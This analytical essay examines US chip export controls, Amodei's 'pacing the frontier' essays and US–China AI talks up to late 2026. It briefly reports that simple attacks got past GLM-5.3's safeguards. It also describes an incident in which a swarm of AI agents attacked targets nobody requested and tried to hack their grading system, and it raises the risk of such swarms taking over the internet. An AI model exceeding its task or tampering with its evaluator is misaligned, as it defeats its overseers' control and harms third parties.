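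The strongest evidence of growing caution is Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back the model's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) cites a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, who believed that no Chinese developer had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying such a release before. It also reports that Z.ai added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work.

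Z.ai then published the weights. Fasano and colleagues, who work for a competitor, found that simple techniques usually got past the safeguards and that the same attacks failed against protected Claude models. Anyone who downloads a model can also retrain it to remove its refusals or run it without the external filters. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic instead require organisations to register before using their models that are best at exploiting security flaws. Z.ai's delay gave defenders two weeks to prepare, whereas a registration rule can restrict access for as long as a model is dangerous.

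A shortage of chips may have contributed to Z.ai's decision to publish its model weights, but companies can choose to publish without one. Meta published the weights of its Llama models even though export controls did not limit its supply of chips. Chinese companies may also publish to win foreign users or because their domestic rivals do.

GLM-5.3 also shows a limit to what denying compute can achieve. The *GLM-5.3* model card attributes every gain over GLM-5.2 to post-training, the further training of an existing model, and reports that the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". Without training a new base model, Z.ai more than doubled the score on tests of exploiting security flaws. A government that tries to prevent dangerous capabilities by restricting the largest training runs could miss a gain like this.

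Published commitments are another possible measure of care. In May 2024 Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, promising to publish a framework for managing severe risks. The leading American developers signed too, and California's SB 53 legally requires the largest of them to publish such a framework. But signing reveals little about a company's daily practice, and nothing about whether a shortage of chips affected it.

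Researchers could learn more from the sudden changes in American policy. They could compare how Chinese developers tested their models before and after the H20 restriction of April 2025, and check whether companies that depended on the H20 behaved differently from those with other chips. But they have little data for such comparisons. According to Just Security, the British institute published evaluations only of American systems until 2026, and US testing of Chinese models was "slow and sporadic". The American centre tested DeepSeek's R1 model within a week of its release in January 2025, but the results stayed inside the government for months. CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models that September, almost three years after the first controls.

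## Why safety advocates argue in national-security terms, and whether they should

Many people whose main worry is an AI catastrophe support the chip controls, and some call them a safety measure. Zilan Qian, who writes about AI and China, objected to that label in "Why We Shouldn't Call Export Controls 'AI Safety'". "Export Controls Are AI Safety", a reply in the newsletter Silicon Ranch, defends the label but concedes much of her case.

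### The dispute over the label

According to the reply, Qian's central claim is that export controls are not AI safety, and that Americans who conflate the two make it harder to work on safety with people in China and elsewhere. She describes American researchers who told Chinese nationals about their work on export controls, or assumed those nationals would support it.

The Silicon Ranch writer thinks these researchers reason that everyone wants to avoid an existential catastrophe, that the spread of powerful AI makes one more likely, and that export controls limit the spread, so everyone should support export controls. The writer accepts the premises but not the conclusion.

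The argument assumes that having fewer developers reduces risk. The formal models only partly support this, because an agreement among developers can matter more than their number. The controls also have not removed China from the race. Some people who worry about superintelligence doubt that the controls help at all. On the Effective Altruism Forum, alesziegler wrote that the arguments against easing the controls "just don't make sense".

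The Silicon Ranch writer also concedes that the safety case for holding back Chinese frontier models is unclear, because current models seem well short of being dangerous. That view of current models is harder to maintain now that Z.ai has published the weights of GLM-5.3, which has advanced hacking abilities. The writer would rather let Chinese companies rent monitored compute than buy chips.

People who agree that only a few should control powerful AI may disagree about who those few should be. According to the writer, American researchers often assume that the United States should have control, perhaps with other democracies. Qian describes this kind of bias as "your butt decides your head", meaning that people's position shapes their opinions. The writer agrees with her that Americans should not expect Chinese researchers to help with export controls, but argues that a policy can reduce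 existential risk even if it creates winners and losers.

That is logically sound, but it leaves open whether the United States would use its power carefully. The writer also wants "AI safety" to cover human rights abuses by the people who use AI. This broader definition makes it much easier to describe keeping chips from the Chinese government as a safety policy, but it also makes the term less specific to the risk of extinction, the concern that American and Chinese researchers are most likely to share.

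The writer accepts that containing China somewhat hampers engagement with it, but thinks both can continue because different organisations handle them. The US government and the think tank RAND work on controls, while METR, which evaluates AI models, and Concordia AI lead the engagement. The writer adds that Chinese companies and officials have their own reasons to fear a catastrophe, and that it is condescending to think they would do nothing about safety without Western help.

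The writer compares the situation to nuclear weapons, where the best policy is to stop their spread while cooperating on matters such as reactor safety and waste. Stopping the spread without cooperating is still better than relying on diplomacy alone. But China has made no bargain over chips like the one most countries without nuclear weapons accepted. Those countries renounced the weapons in a treaty that promised them access to civilian nuclear technology and committed the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament.

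Qian's anecdotes show that some American researchers misjudge their Chinese colleagues, but not how common this is. A Chinese researcher who objects to losing access to chips would probably object whatever the policy was called. Still, advocates would lose little by calling export controls a security policy that they support for safety reasons, and would be less likely to surprise the people they hope to work with.

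### Dario Amodei from 2017 to 2026

Anthropic campaigns for chip controls and would also have to follow any international agreement to slow down, so the division of labour that the Silicon Ranch writer describes does not apply to it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has gradually come to argue for both the controls and such an agreement.

In 2017, while at OpenAI, Amodei warned that a race between the United States and China could lead to safety catastrophes. By October 2024, he saw an American lead as part of the solution. In his essay "Machines of Loving Grace", he called for a coalition of democracies to gain a clear advantage in AI, partly by keeping chips and chipmaking equipment from adversaries. In January 2025, after DeepSeek's models drew worldwide attention, he wrote that well-enforced export controls would largely determine whether the United States alone had the most powerful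 AI or China had it too.

Anthropic took this argument to the Senate that December. Its witness, Tarun Chhabra, had explained the thinking behind the first controls in 2022 as a White House official. Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and the tools for making them the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap. He also said the Biden administration had not acted quickly or decisively enough.

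At Davos in January 2026, Amodei compared the Trump administration's decision to allow chip sales to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Brussels Report. He made a more measured argument that month in his essay "The Adolescence of Technology". He wrote that China was several years behind in producing frontier chips in quantity, and that the critical period for AI would probably fall within those years. He saw "no reason to give a giant boost" to China's AI industry during that time (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). In May Anthropic published two scenarios for 2028. In the first, the United States had a commanding lead. In the second, China had nearly caught up or overtaken it, and authoritarian governments were shaping the rules for AI.

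In July 2026 Amodei also signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter about slowing AI development that employees of frontier AI companies published on the 28th. It had 1,324 signatures when the programmer Simon Willison described it. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI to found Safe Superintelligence. The letter said that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them (Fortune, 2026).

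The open letter by frontier lab employees asked mainly for international cooperation and did not appeal to the need to beat China. Its signatories were worried about intense competitive pressure. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) says that no company can risk slowing down alone. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz endorsed the request in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and pointed out that it was for preparation, not an immediate slowdown.

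In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) called for an actual slowdown. Amodei thought the 2023 proposals for a pause had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He changed his mind for two reasons. First, since about the summer, AI had been greatly speeding up the development of its own successors. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and the company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and had tried to hack the system that graded their work. Amodei feared that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

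Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each frontier company, that companies in democracies coordinate on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. According to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, he also asked Washington to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to crack down on smuggling and remote access. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined possible US legislation. He again called for coordinating with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", and he rejected a pause partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first.

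Amodei has held much the same view on chips since 2024, but in 2026 he changed his view of how fast American companies should go. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) discusses a passage of the September essay in which he argues for combining the two positions. He argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed by more, those projects could pull ahead. They would then run risks that American companies are "carefully preventing", and if they avoided disaster, China could dominate democracies militarily. In this argument, denying China chips protects the lead that gives American companies time for safety work.

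But the lead may be too short. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Epoch AI puts the average gap between American and Chinese models at seven months, which is 5 to 17 months less than that. In Gan's model, a follower takes 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, which is still only the low end of Amodei's range. Unless the real lead is longer than public models suggest, the extra time would have to come from a wider lead or an agreement with China, and trying to widen the lead could make an agreement harder to reach.

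### Amodei's critics

Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop developing AI while China continues, but thinks Amodei has not shown how dangerous a Chinese lead would be. A country with a better model still needs minerals, factories, energy and trained engineers to build military drones. Bauschard also finds it contradictory to warn that AI could escape human control but assume, when discussing China, that it will obey whichever government builds it. Amodei can answer that both dangers are real, and his passage on China does mention the risk of Chinese developers losing control.

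Bauschard's worry about how China would react to a large American lead is harder to answer. He cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that Chinese leaders might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development if they thought American companies were close to AGI. In the two-team race model, this would count as a rise in enmity, which could cancel the benefit of a wider lead.

Amodei's case also depends on American developers using the extra time well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

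Other critics question whether Amodei is the right person to make the case. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to go public. He asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses the company of unfounded confidence in its beliefs about China.

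A financial interest is a reason to check an argument carefully, but it does not make the argument wrong. Anthropic's conduct is mixed evidence about its motives. According to Chhabra, in September 2025 the company stopped serving companies anywhere in the world majority-owned by entities based in China or other restricted regions. It presumably lost customers as a result. But chip controls also hold back its Chinese competitors.

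### What the national-security argument has won

Helen Toner of CSET explained the political appeal of the argument in an interview with Robert Wiblin. She said "China bad" was one of the few things people in US policy could agree on, so they could support a measure that would hurt China without being clear about the measure's goals.

Federal policy since 2022 seems to support her account. President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on large training runs but kept the chip controls, though he loosened them for a time. National-security powers have even held back American models. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, Fortune reports, and OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials judged its capabilities to be similar. Advocates could reasonably conclude that officials respond to security arguments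 when they would ignore a warning about accidents.

It is much less clear that the advocates' choice of argument produced these results. Officials had their own military reasons for the 2022 rule, whatever influence safety researchers may have had on it. California and New York also adopted laws on frontier models in 2025, so legislators will sometimes act on risks that do not depend on rivalry with China. Toner's remark is informed testimony about the mood in Washington, but it is not evidence that any legislator changed a vote because advocates talked about China.

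### Allies who want speed

The national-security argument brings in allies who do not share safety advocates' main concern. Silicon Ranch notes that China hawks and protectionists support the controls for reasons unrelated to existential risk. The controls keep chips out of China whatever each supporter's reasons, but those reasons matter when the coalition has to decide what to do with the American lead. Safety advocates may want to use it to slow down, but allies who want the United States to stay as far ahead as possible have no reason to agree.

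Amodei ran into this problem in September, when Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, cited the rivalry with China to argue against his proposal and praised President Trump's instincts about the race. A politician can accept all of Amodei's arguments about chips and still reject everything he says about pacing AI development.

Opponents of domestic regulation use the same argument. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies promote the idea of a race with China in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. In an essay against AI safety regulation, the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that the greatest risk of AI was that China would achieve global dominance. Alexandr Wang, who has argued for years that America must win the race, also co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*.

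Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* answers these opponents without disputing that there is a race. It estimates that safety rules would reduce the United States' lead by perhaps 1 or 2 per cent, and it recommends preserving the American advantage in compute for as long as possible. This is a good defence of modest requirements such as testing and reporting, but not of pacing, which deliberately uses up part of the lead.

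Technology companies would probably have used the race argument even if safety advocates had never mentioned China. But an advocate who has told Congress that a Chinese lead would be disastrous will find it harder to argue later that the country can safely slow down.

### Credibility in China

Critics also expect advocates to lose credibility in China if they present safety and containment as one policy. The evidence so far is mixed. For *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (AI Frontiers, 2026), a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI examined 61 mainland Chinese sources that discussed four Western essays, including *Superintelligence Strategy* and Amodei's "The Adolescence of Technology". Of these sources, 85 per cent took no position on the essays. One popular account called Amodei "gentle and elegant", although his essay describes the Chinese Communist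 Party as a serious threat.

Many Chinese readers may not have seen that part. Competition between the United States and China was a central theme of all four essays, but only 43 per cent of the sources mentioned it, and for Amodei's essay the figure was 18 per cent. One financial news provider translated nearly all of Amodei's essay but left out the paragraph that singled out the Party. A recruitment firm replaced the Party's name with "large state entities". The researcher thinks editors and contributors probably made these changes without instructions from the state.

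The study therefore shows that Western warnings about AI can reach many Chinese readers, probably more than a million in the case of Amodei's essay. It does not show that these readers would be as receptive if they also saw the arguments for containing China. The study covers media commentary, which may be a poor guide to whether Chinese scientists are willing to work with Americans.

The reaction to Amodei's September essay was much more hostile. China's commerce ministry condemned it, and the state-run Global Times quoted three Chinese researchers who argued that he wanted cooperation and containment at the same time, according to Stan. One of them, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Another, Liu Shaoshan of the Shenzhen Institute, argued that an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" when people describe AI as deciding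 national security and the future of civilisation. If Chinese officials see Anthropic this way, they may treat its safety proposals as moves by the American government.

Xiao (2026) had made a related point in May in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*, writing that Americans increasingly saw technological competition as a matter of national security, whether or not their beliefs about China were fully substantiated. A Chinese state-controlled newspaper chose which researchers to quote in September, so their comments are weak evidence of what Chinese scientists think in private. They do show that Chinese media will not always leave out the passages about China.

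### Surveys and experiments

Public opinion surveys could help settle whether the national-security argument is needed at all. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people in seven countries how strongly they agreed, on a seven-point scale, that AI requires regulation. Support was highest in China, the United Kingdom and the United States, and lowest, though still substantial, in South Africa and India. People who saw AI as a high risk and those who knew more about it were more supportive, while political ideology made no clear difference.

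These results suggest that advocates may not need to talk about China to win over the general public, including conservatives. However, the analysis of ideology combined all seven countries, so it could hide a political divide in the United States. The researchers also ran an experiment that varied the features of possible regulations and compared people's preferences for AI in workplaces, policing and warfare. The experiment can show which rules people prefer, but not whether hearing about a race with China would change their minds.

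*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) used a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans to study support for slowing AI development and banning some advanced systems. The study examined perceived risk and trust in government, AI companies and the technology itself, and accounted for political orientation. It did not examine rivalry with China as a factor.

A 2018 experiment comes closer to the question. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe told 2,000 American adults that an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some then read an argument for investing heavily to stay ahead, while others read about the dangers of an arms race or about the two countries' common humanity. The messages mostly had little effect, but the warning about the dangers of an arms race reduced support for investing more in military AI. Because Zhang and Dafoe told every participant about the race,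 including those who read no further argument, their experiment cannot show the effect of mentioning it. They also asked about military investment and cooperation with China, not about chip controls or domestic regulation.

None of these three studies directly tests whether talk of a race with China changes support for AI regulation, chip controls or a treaty. A direct test would give randomly chosen groups the same proposal with a safety argument, a national-security argument or no argument, then ask about all three policies. The test would be especially useful if it showed whether people who accept chip controls because of China become less willing to accept limits on American companies. Even then, the results might not apply to members of Congress and their staff, whom advocates are usually trying to persuade.

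## What the record of US–China talks shows

Silicon Ranch predicted that containment and engagement would coexist because different organisations would handle them. In the official talks, however, the same people have often handled both. Tarun Chhabra, who had explained the reasoning for the first chip controls, co-led the American delegation when the two governments first met to discuss AI, in Geneva in May 2024. By 2026 trade negotiators had taken over the talks. If chip controls prevent cooperation on AI, the effect should appear in these meetings, since Chinese officials could refuse to discuss safety until the Americans made concessions on chips.

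### Controls and talks since 2023

If the controls block cooperation, talks should stall when a government tightens its controls and advance when it loosens them.

| Period | Changes in controls | Diplomatic steps |
|---|---|---|
| **October–November 2023** | The US extends its limits to more chips (17 October). | Both governments sign the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks (1 November). Biden and Xi agree to hold talks on AI (15 November). |
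| **May 2024** | No major change | AI talks in Geneva (14 May) |
| **November–December 2024** | The US restricts high-bandwidth memory (2 December). China bans exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the US (3 December). | Biden and Xi agree that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons (16 November). |
| **April–July 2025** | The US requires licences for the H20 and restricts chip-design software. China restricts rare earths. Both begin easing these measures in June. | A trade truce, with no agreement on AI safety |
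| **September–November 2025** | The US extends its restrictions to affiliates of listed companies. China announces much wider rare-earth controls. Both suspend these measures for a year. | Trump and Xi meet in Busan (30 October) and settle a truce, with no agreement on AI safety. |
| **January 2026** | The US opens H200 sales to case-by-case review. | No AI talks until May |
| **May 2026** | BIS confirms that the headquarters test still applies (31 May). | Trump and Xi discuss AI safety in Beijing. |
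| **September–October 2026** | China proposes controls on 23 AI technologies (16 October). | Negotiators discuss AI in New York (20 September). The Washington summit sets up an AI dialogue and an incident channel. |
| **November 2026** | Both governments extend suspensions agreed in 2025. The US announces its rule on remote access (16 November). | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen (19 November) and, by the American account, agree that humans should be involved in major military decisions. |

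The dates don't fit the predicted pattern. Biden and Xi agreed to hold AI talks 29 days after the US tightened its controls in October 2023. Trump and Xi reached their understanding on military AI three days after BIS announced the rule on remote access, on the day the rule took effect. After the US loosened its controls in July 2025, ten months passed before the leaders discussed AI safety in Beijing.

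Tightening probably did not help the talks either. Governments usually fix summit dates well in advance, and officials can publish a rule before a summit or hold it until afterwards. The December 2024 controls came 16 days after the nuclear statement, so American officials were almost certainly preparing them while Biden met Xi. Domestic politics can also affect when a rule comes out. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS issued the November 2026 rule amid worldwide attention to chip smuggling and predictions of intense scrutiny from Congress.

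American restrictions on individual Chinese companies followed a similar pattern. According to CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, the United States added an average of 50 Chinese companies a year to the Entity List from 2019 to 2022, then 154 in 2023 and 264 in 2024. The Geneva talks and the nuclear statement also took place in 2024, the year with the most additions.

### What the two governments agreed

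The Geneva meeting ended without an agreement. The White House said US officials had raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese foreign ministry said its officials had protested US restrictions on China's AI sector. The governments later discussed a second round but did not hold one before Biden left office.

The November 2024 nuclear statement expressed a shared principle but did not oblige either country to change its weapons or let the other check its command systems.

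Accounts of the Beijing summit in May 2026 differ slightly. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that the two countries agreed to launch a new round of talks on AI safety. Stan writes that they discussed shared safety standards but reached no agreement. Both accounts would be accurate if the leaders agreed to keep talking but signed nothing. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said chip controls had not come up.

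On 20 September, four days before Xi arrived at the White House, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that each country alert the other to AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Greer said the talks had excluded controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and it describes these controls as the issue Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen. China's commerce ministry nevertheless described the meeting as the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultations (*China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, Global Times, 2026).

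At the Washington summit, the two governments set up a dialogue on AI "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Their statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ slightly. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and the Chinese State Council "in November 2026". The White House also said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the State Council's English text calls it AI.

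Neither government has explained how the channel would work. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to disclose. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that the public also did not know who would staff it or what would follow an alert.

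The understanding reached in Shenzhen on 19 November is broader than the nuclear statement but less precise. Bessent described it to CNBC the next day, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said at one point that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and at another that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The second version would allow an autonomous weapon to choose its own targets once a commander had started the operation. Bessent also presented the understanding as one of the trip's major achievements. Given the disagreement in September over what to call the technology, one side's summary is weak evidence of what both accepted.

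None of these steps covers compute. Neither government has agreed to limit its chips, data centres or the size of its training runs, or to let the other inspect them.

There is also no clear public evidence that the November dialogue took place. On 8 October a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the dialogue would be held and whether senior officials would attend. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, referred the question to the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*. As late as 24 November, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) described the next session as scheduled for that month. Officials may have met without announcing it, or they may have counted the Shenzhen summit as the session, which Bessent had said would advance the dialogue. But if the session was postponed, neither side seems to have publicly blamed the new chip rule.

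### How Chinese officials and commentators responded

Beijing rejected the idea of slowing AI development shortly before it agreed to discuss AI risks. Stan reports that by 19 September Beijing had dismissed the American industry's slowdown proposal as fearmongering. Nine days later, after the Washington summit, China called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026).

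These positions are consistent because a slowdown while the controls remained in place might leave China permanently behind, but China would benefit from a warning that an AI system had escaped its developer's control regardless of chip sales.

*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), gives a fuller idea of what China might want from the dialogue. Yuyuan Tantian is a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, and the commentary draws on conversations with people close to the Chinese negotiators. It suggests three subjects for November. The governments would first agree on what counts as a major risk and which model behaviour amounts to a serious loss of control. They would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, and what should happen to a government that fails to report one. The third subject is giving more countries a voice in governing AI.

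The commentary did not list chip controls or make easing them a condition for progress. It described cooperation as more likely than a few months earlier and quoted California state senator Jerry McNerney, who suggested that his state could build trust with China while the federal government moved more slowly. An account close to the Chinese state has reasons to sound optimistic before a meeting, but if Beijing had planned to hold up the talks over chips, it could easily have hinted at that here.

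In the Caixin opinion piece, Gilad Abiri proposed that the governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. On 10 November, Bessent had told an audience in New York that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Testing may be easier to agree on than compute, because neither country would have to give up chips or show the other its data centres.

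While the talks continued, China built up export controls of its own. CSIS describes China's 2020 export control law as closely modelled on the American system. From 2023, China required licences to export materials such as gallium, germanium and graphite. The rare-earth rules it announced in October 2025 would have applied to goods made in other countries with Chinese rare earths, much as the American foreign direct product rule applies to chips made in Taiwan. In January 2026, China used export controls against Japan, and over the next two months its exports of the controlled products to Japan fell by 43 per cent and its shipments of rare earths by 78 per cent.

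Beijing has also moved to control AI itself. On 16 October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed restricting exports of 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would cover deploying a restricted model abroad, but not foreigners' use of it through a website or app. It exempts technology that developers have already made public. The ministry gave preventing misuse as one of its aims, so China, like the United States, has a proposal that combines a safety reason with a competitive one. A month later, American officials restricted the kind of remote use that the Chinese draft would not cover.

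### Controls as a bargaining chip

The two governments have openly exchanged concessions on export controls, but only in trade negotiations. CSIS describes how this began in 2025. After President Trump's tariffs in April, China added several rare earths to its control list. In May, after American officials issued guidance about Huawei's Ascend AI chips, China stopped exporting rare earths altogether. The United States responded by restricting exports of chip-design software and ethane, which is used to make plastics and has no obvious military importance. In June, China agreed to license rare-earth exports. The United States lifted its new restrictions, allowed licensed sales of the H20 chip and at least implied that it would not add further controls.

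The same thing happened that autumn. In September BIS extended its restrictions to companies at least 50 per cent owned by firms on its lists (the "affiliates rule"), and about two weeks later China announced wider rare-earth controls. At the end of October each side agreed to suspend its measures for a year. Under the American notice in the Federal Register, the affiliates rule was to return automatically on 10 November 2026.

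The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) postponed the return of the expanded controls until 10 January 2027. On 9 November, China announced that it would suspend its export controls on 16 American organisations for another two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026) reports a similar extension for American companies that China had barred from trade and new investment. Beijing attributed both decisions to the September trade talks, where the two sides first discussed AI.

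China kept to this arrangement after BIS tightened US chip controls on 16 November 2026 by announcing the rule on remote access. In December 2024, China had responded to new US controls within a day by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It suspended that ban in November 2025, and on 24 November 2026 it extended the suspension until 27 January 2027 (People's Daily's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026)). China may still retaliate later or in some other way.

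These exchanges suggest that a future deal could include relief from chip controls. So far, they have not advanced the safety goals behind those controls. The United States received access to minerals, and China received chips, software and relief from other restrictions, but neither country promised to test a model or limit a training run.

CSIS thinks the bargaining has damaged the controls. If officials trade away a restriction they once called essential to national security, allies may suspect that future restrictions also have an economic purpose, and may fear being left worse off if Washington changes its mind. Chinese companies also have good reason to replace American products permanently. When the United States cut off China's access to chip-design software in 2025, Beijing redirected money to Chinese developers, and it remained just as eager for domestic alternatives after the ban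 was lifted a few weeks later.

American chips may also be losing their value as leverage. Bessent said after Shenzhen that China had ordered few H200s while it tried to develop its own chips, and the United States can't gain much by offering a product that Chinese customs has been blocking. China might value chipmaking equipment more, but the equipment would also help China make its own chips, leaving the United States with less to withhold in later negotiations.

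### The embargo on the Soviet bloc

The Cold War offers a longer record of technology denial alongside arms control. From 1950 to 1994, the United States and its allies restricted sales to the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). Its members, which came to include Japan and nearly all of NATO, controlled weapons, nuclear technology, and civilian goods with military uses, such as computers and precision machine tools.

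The embargo was in force throughout the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which began in November 1969. In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting missile defences and a five-year agreement freezing the number of launchers for long-range missiles. A stricter embargo did not prevent a more demanding treaty. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, CoCom stopped granting exceptions for sales to the Soviet Union, a policy that lasted until 1989. In 1987, news that a Japanese and a Norwegian company had sold the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers caused an uproar in Congress. That December, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres and to let inspectors check.

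The Cold War record doesn't clearly support CSIS's claim that export controls were historically "never treated as bargaining chips". President Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger linked trade to Soviet conduct in other areas. In 1972, the year of the first SALT agreements, the administration approved the sale of 164 precision grinding machines for making tiny ball bearings. Critics later said the machines helped make Soviet missiles more accurate. In July 1978 President Carter blocked the sale of an American computer to the Soviet news agency TASS after the trials of Soviet dissidents. Eleven months later he and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the second SALT treaty.

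Tighter export controls and stalled diplomacy can have the same cause. In January 1980, because of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate to delay considering that treaty, and his administration suspended licences for high-technology exports to the Soviet Union. Someone who knew only about those two steps might conclude that the tighter controls had ended arms control. Similarly, if US–China talks broke down soon after a new chip rule, a crisis over Taiwan could have caused both.

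An agreement on AI compute would be harder to reach than the SALT agreements. CoCom's export controls mainly denied the Soviet Union computers and manufacturing equipment, while SALT limited missiles, which the Soviet Union could build without those imports. By the time the talks began, it had roughly as many land-based long-range missiles as the United States, so each country had something comparable to give up. A treaty on compute would limit what the United States is withholding from China. Freezing both countries' compute at existing levels would preserve the American advantage, while an equal ceiling might require the United States to shut down much of its capacity.

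Verifying compliance was also easier in 1972 because each country could count the other's missile silos by satellite, which is impossible with training runs. CoCom is good evidence that an embargo and an arms treaty can coexist, but it gives much less reason to expect a treaty on the embargoed goods themselves.

### Obstacle, irrelevance or leverage

Chip controls have not blocked all US–China cooperation on AI. While the controls were in force, the two governments held talks, issued a statement on nuclear weapons and agreed to set up an incident channel. Beijing does sometimes break off talks to punish Washington, but it has publicly done so over Taiwan, and it has not publicly ended an AI dialogue over chips. It cancelled several military dialogues and suspended climate talks after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in August 2022, two months before the first chip controls.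 In July 2024 it suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

A weaker claim is more plausible, that resentment over the controls could hinder an agreement to limit compute. Nearly everything the governments have agreed on AI requires little sacrifice from either. An alert about a runaway system helps the country that receives it, and a promise to involve humans in major military operations leaves both sides free to develop their weapons. The United States may even want the talks for competitive reasons. The former officials in Chow's report thought that talks on AI safety would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Governments can take steps like these even when relations are very hostile. A limit on compute would require each government to give up some capability and trust the other to do the same, so resentment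 could matter much more. The protest at Geneva and Beijing's continuing wish to reopen the subject suggest that it would.

The argument that chip controls don't affect the chance of a treaty on compute depends on what American officials say they would accept. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote that dialogue with other countries "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted by Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). A government with these views would probably refuse such a treaty even if it had never imposed chip controls. But the controls are also meant to keep America ahead, so repealing them would not necessarily make Washington more willing to limit its own compute.

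The view that controls serve as bargaining leverage has the best direct evidence, because both governments have repeatedly suspended controls in exchange for concessions. So far, that evidence covers only trade. American negotiators kept chips out of the September talks, so they have not found out what China would offer on AI safety in return for easier access to them. China's refusal of the H200 suggests that Washington would have to offer more than it has so far, which supporters of the national-security rationale would resist more strongly.

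These few cases can't establish how much more the two countries would have agreed to without the controls, because the controls were in force at every meeting. The same Chinese leader also attended every summit, and most of what outsiders know about the meetings comes from officials who wanted them to look successful. One success is enough to disprove the claim that cooperation is impossible, but even several modest ones are weak evidence of whether the two governments could agree on a treaty that neither has formally proposed.

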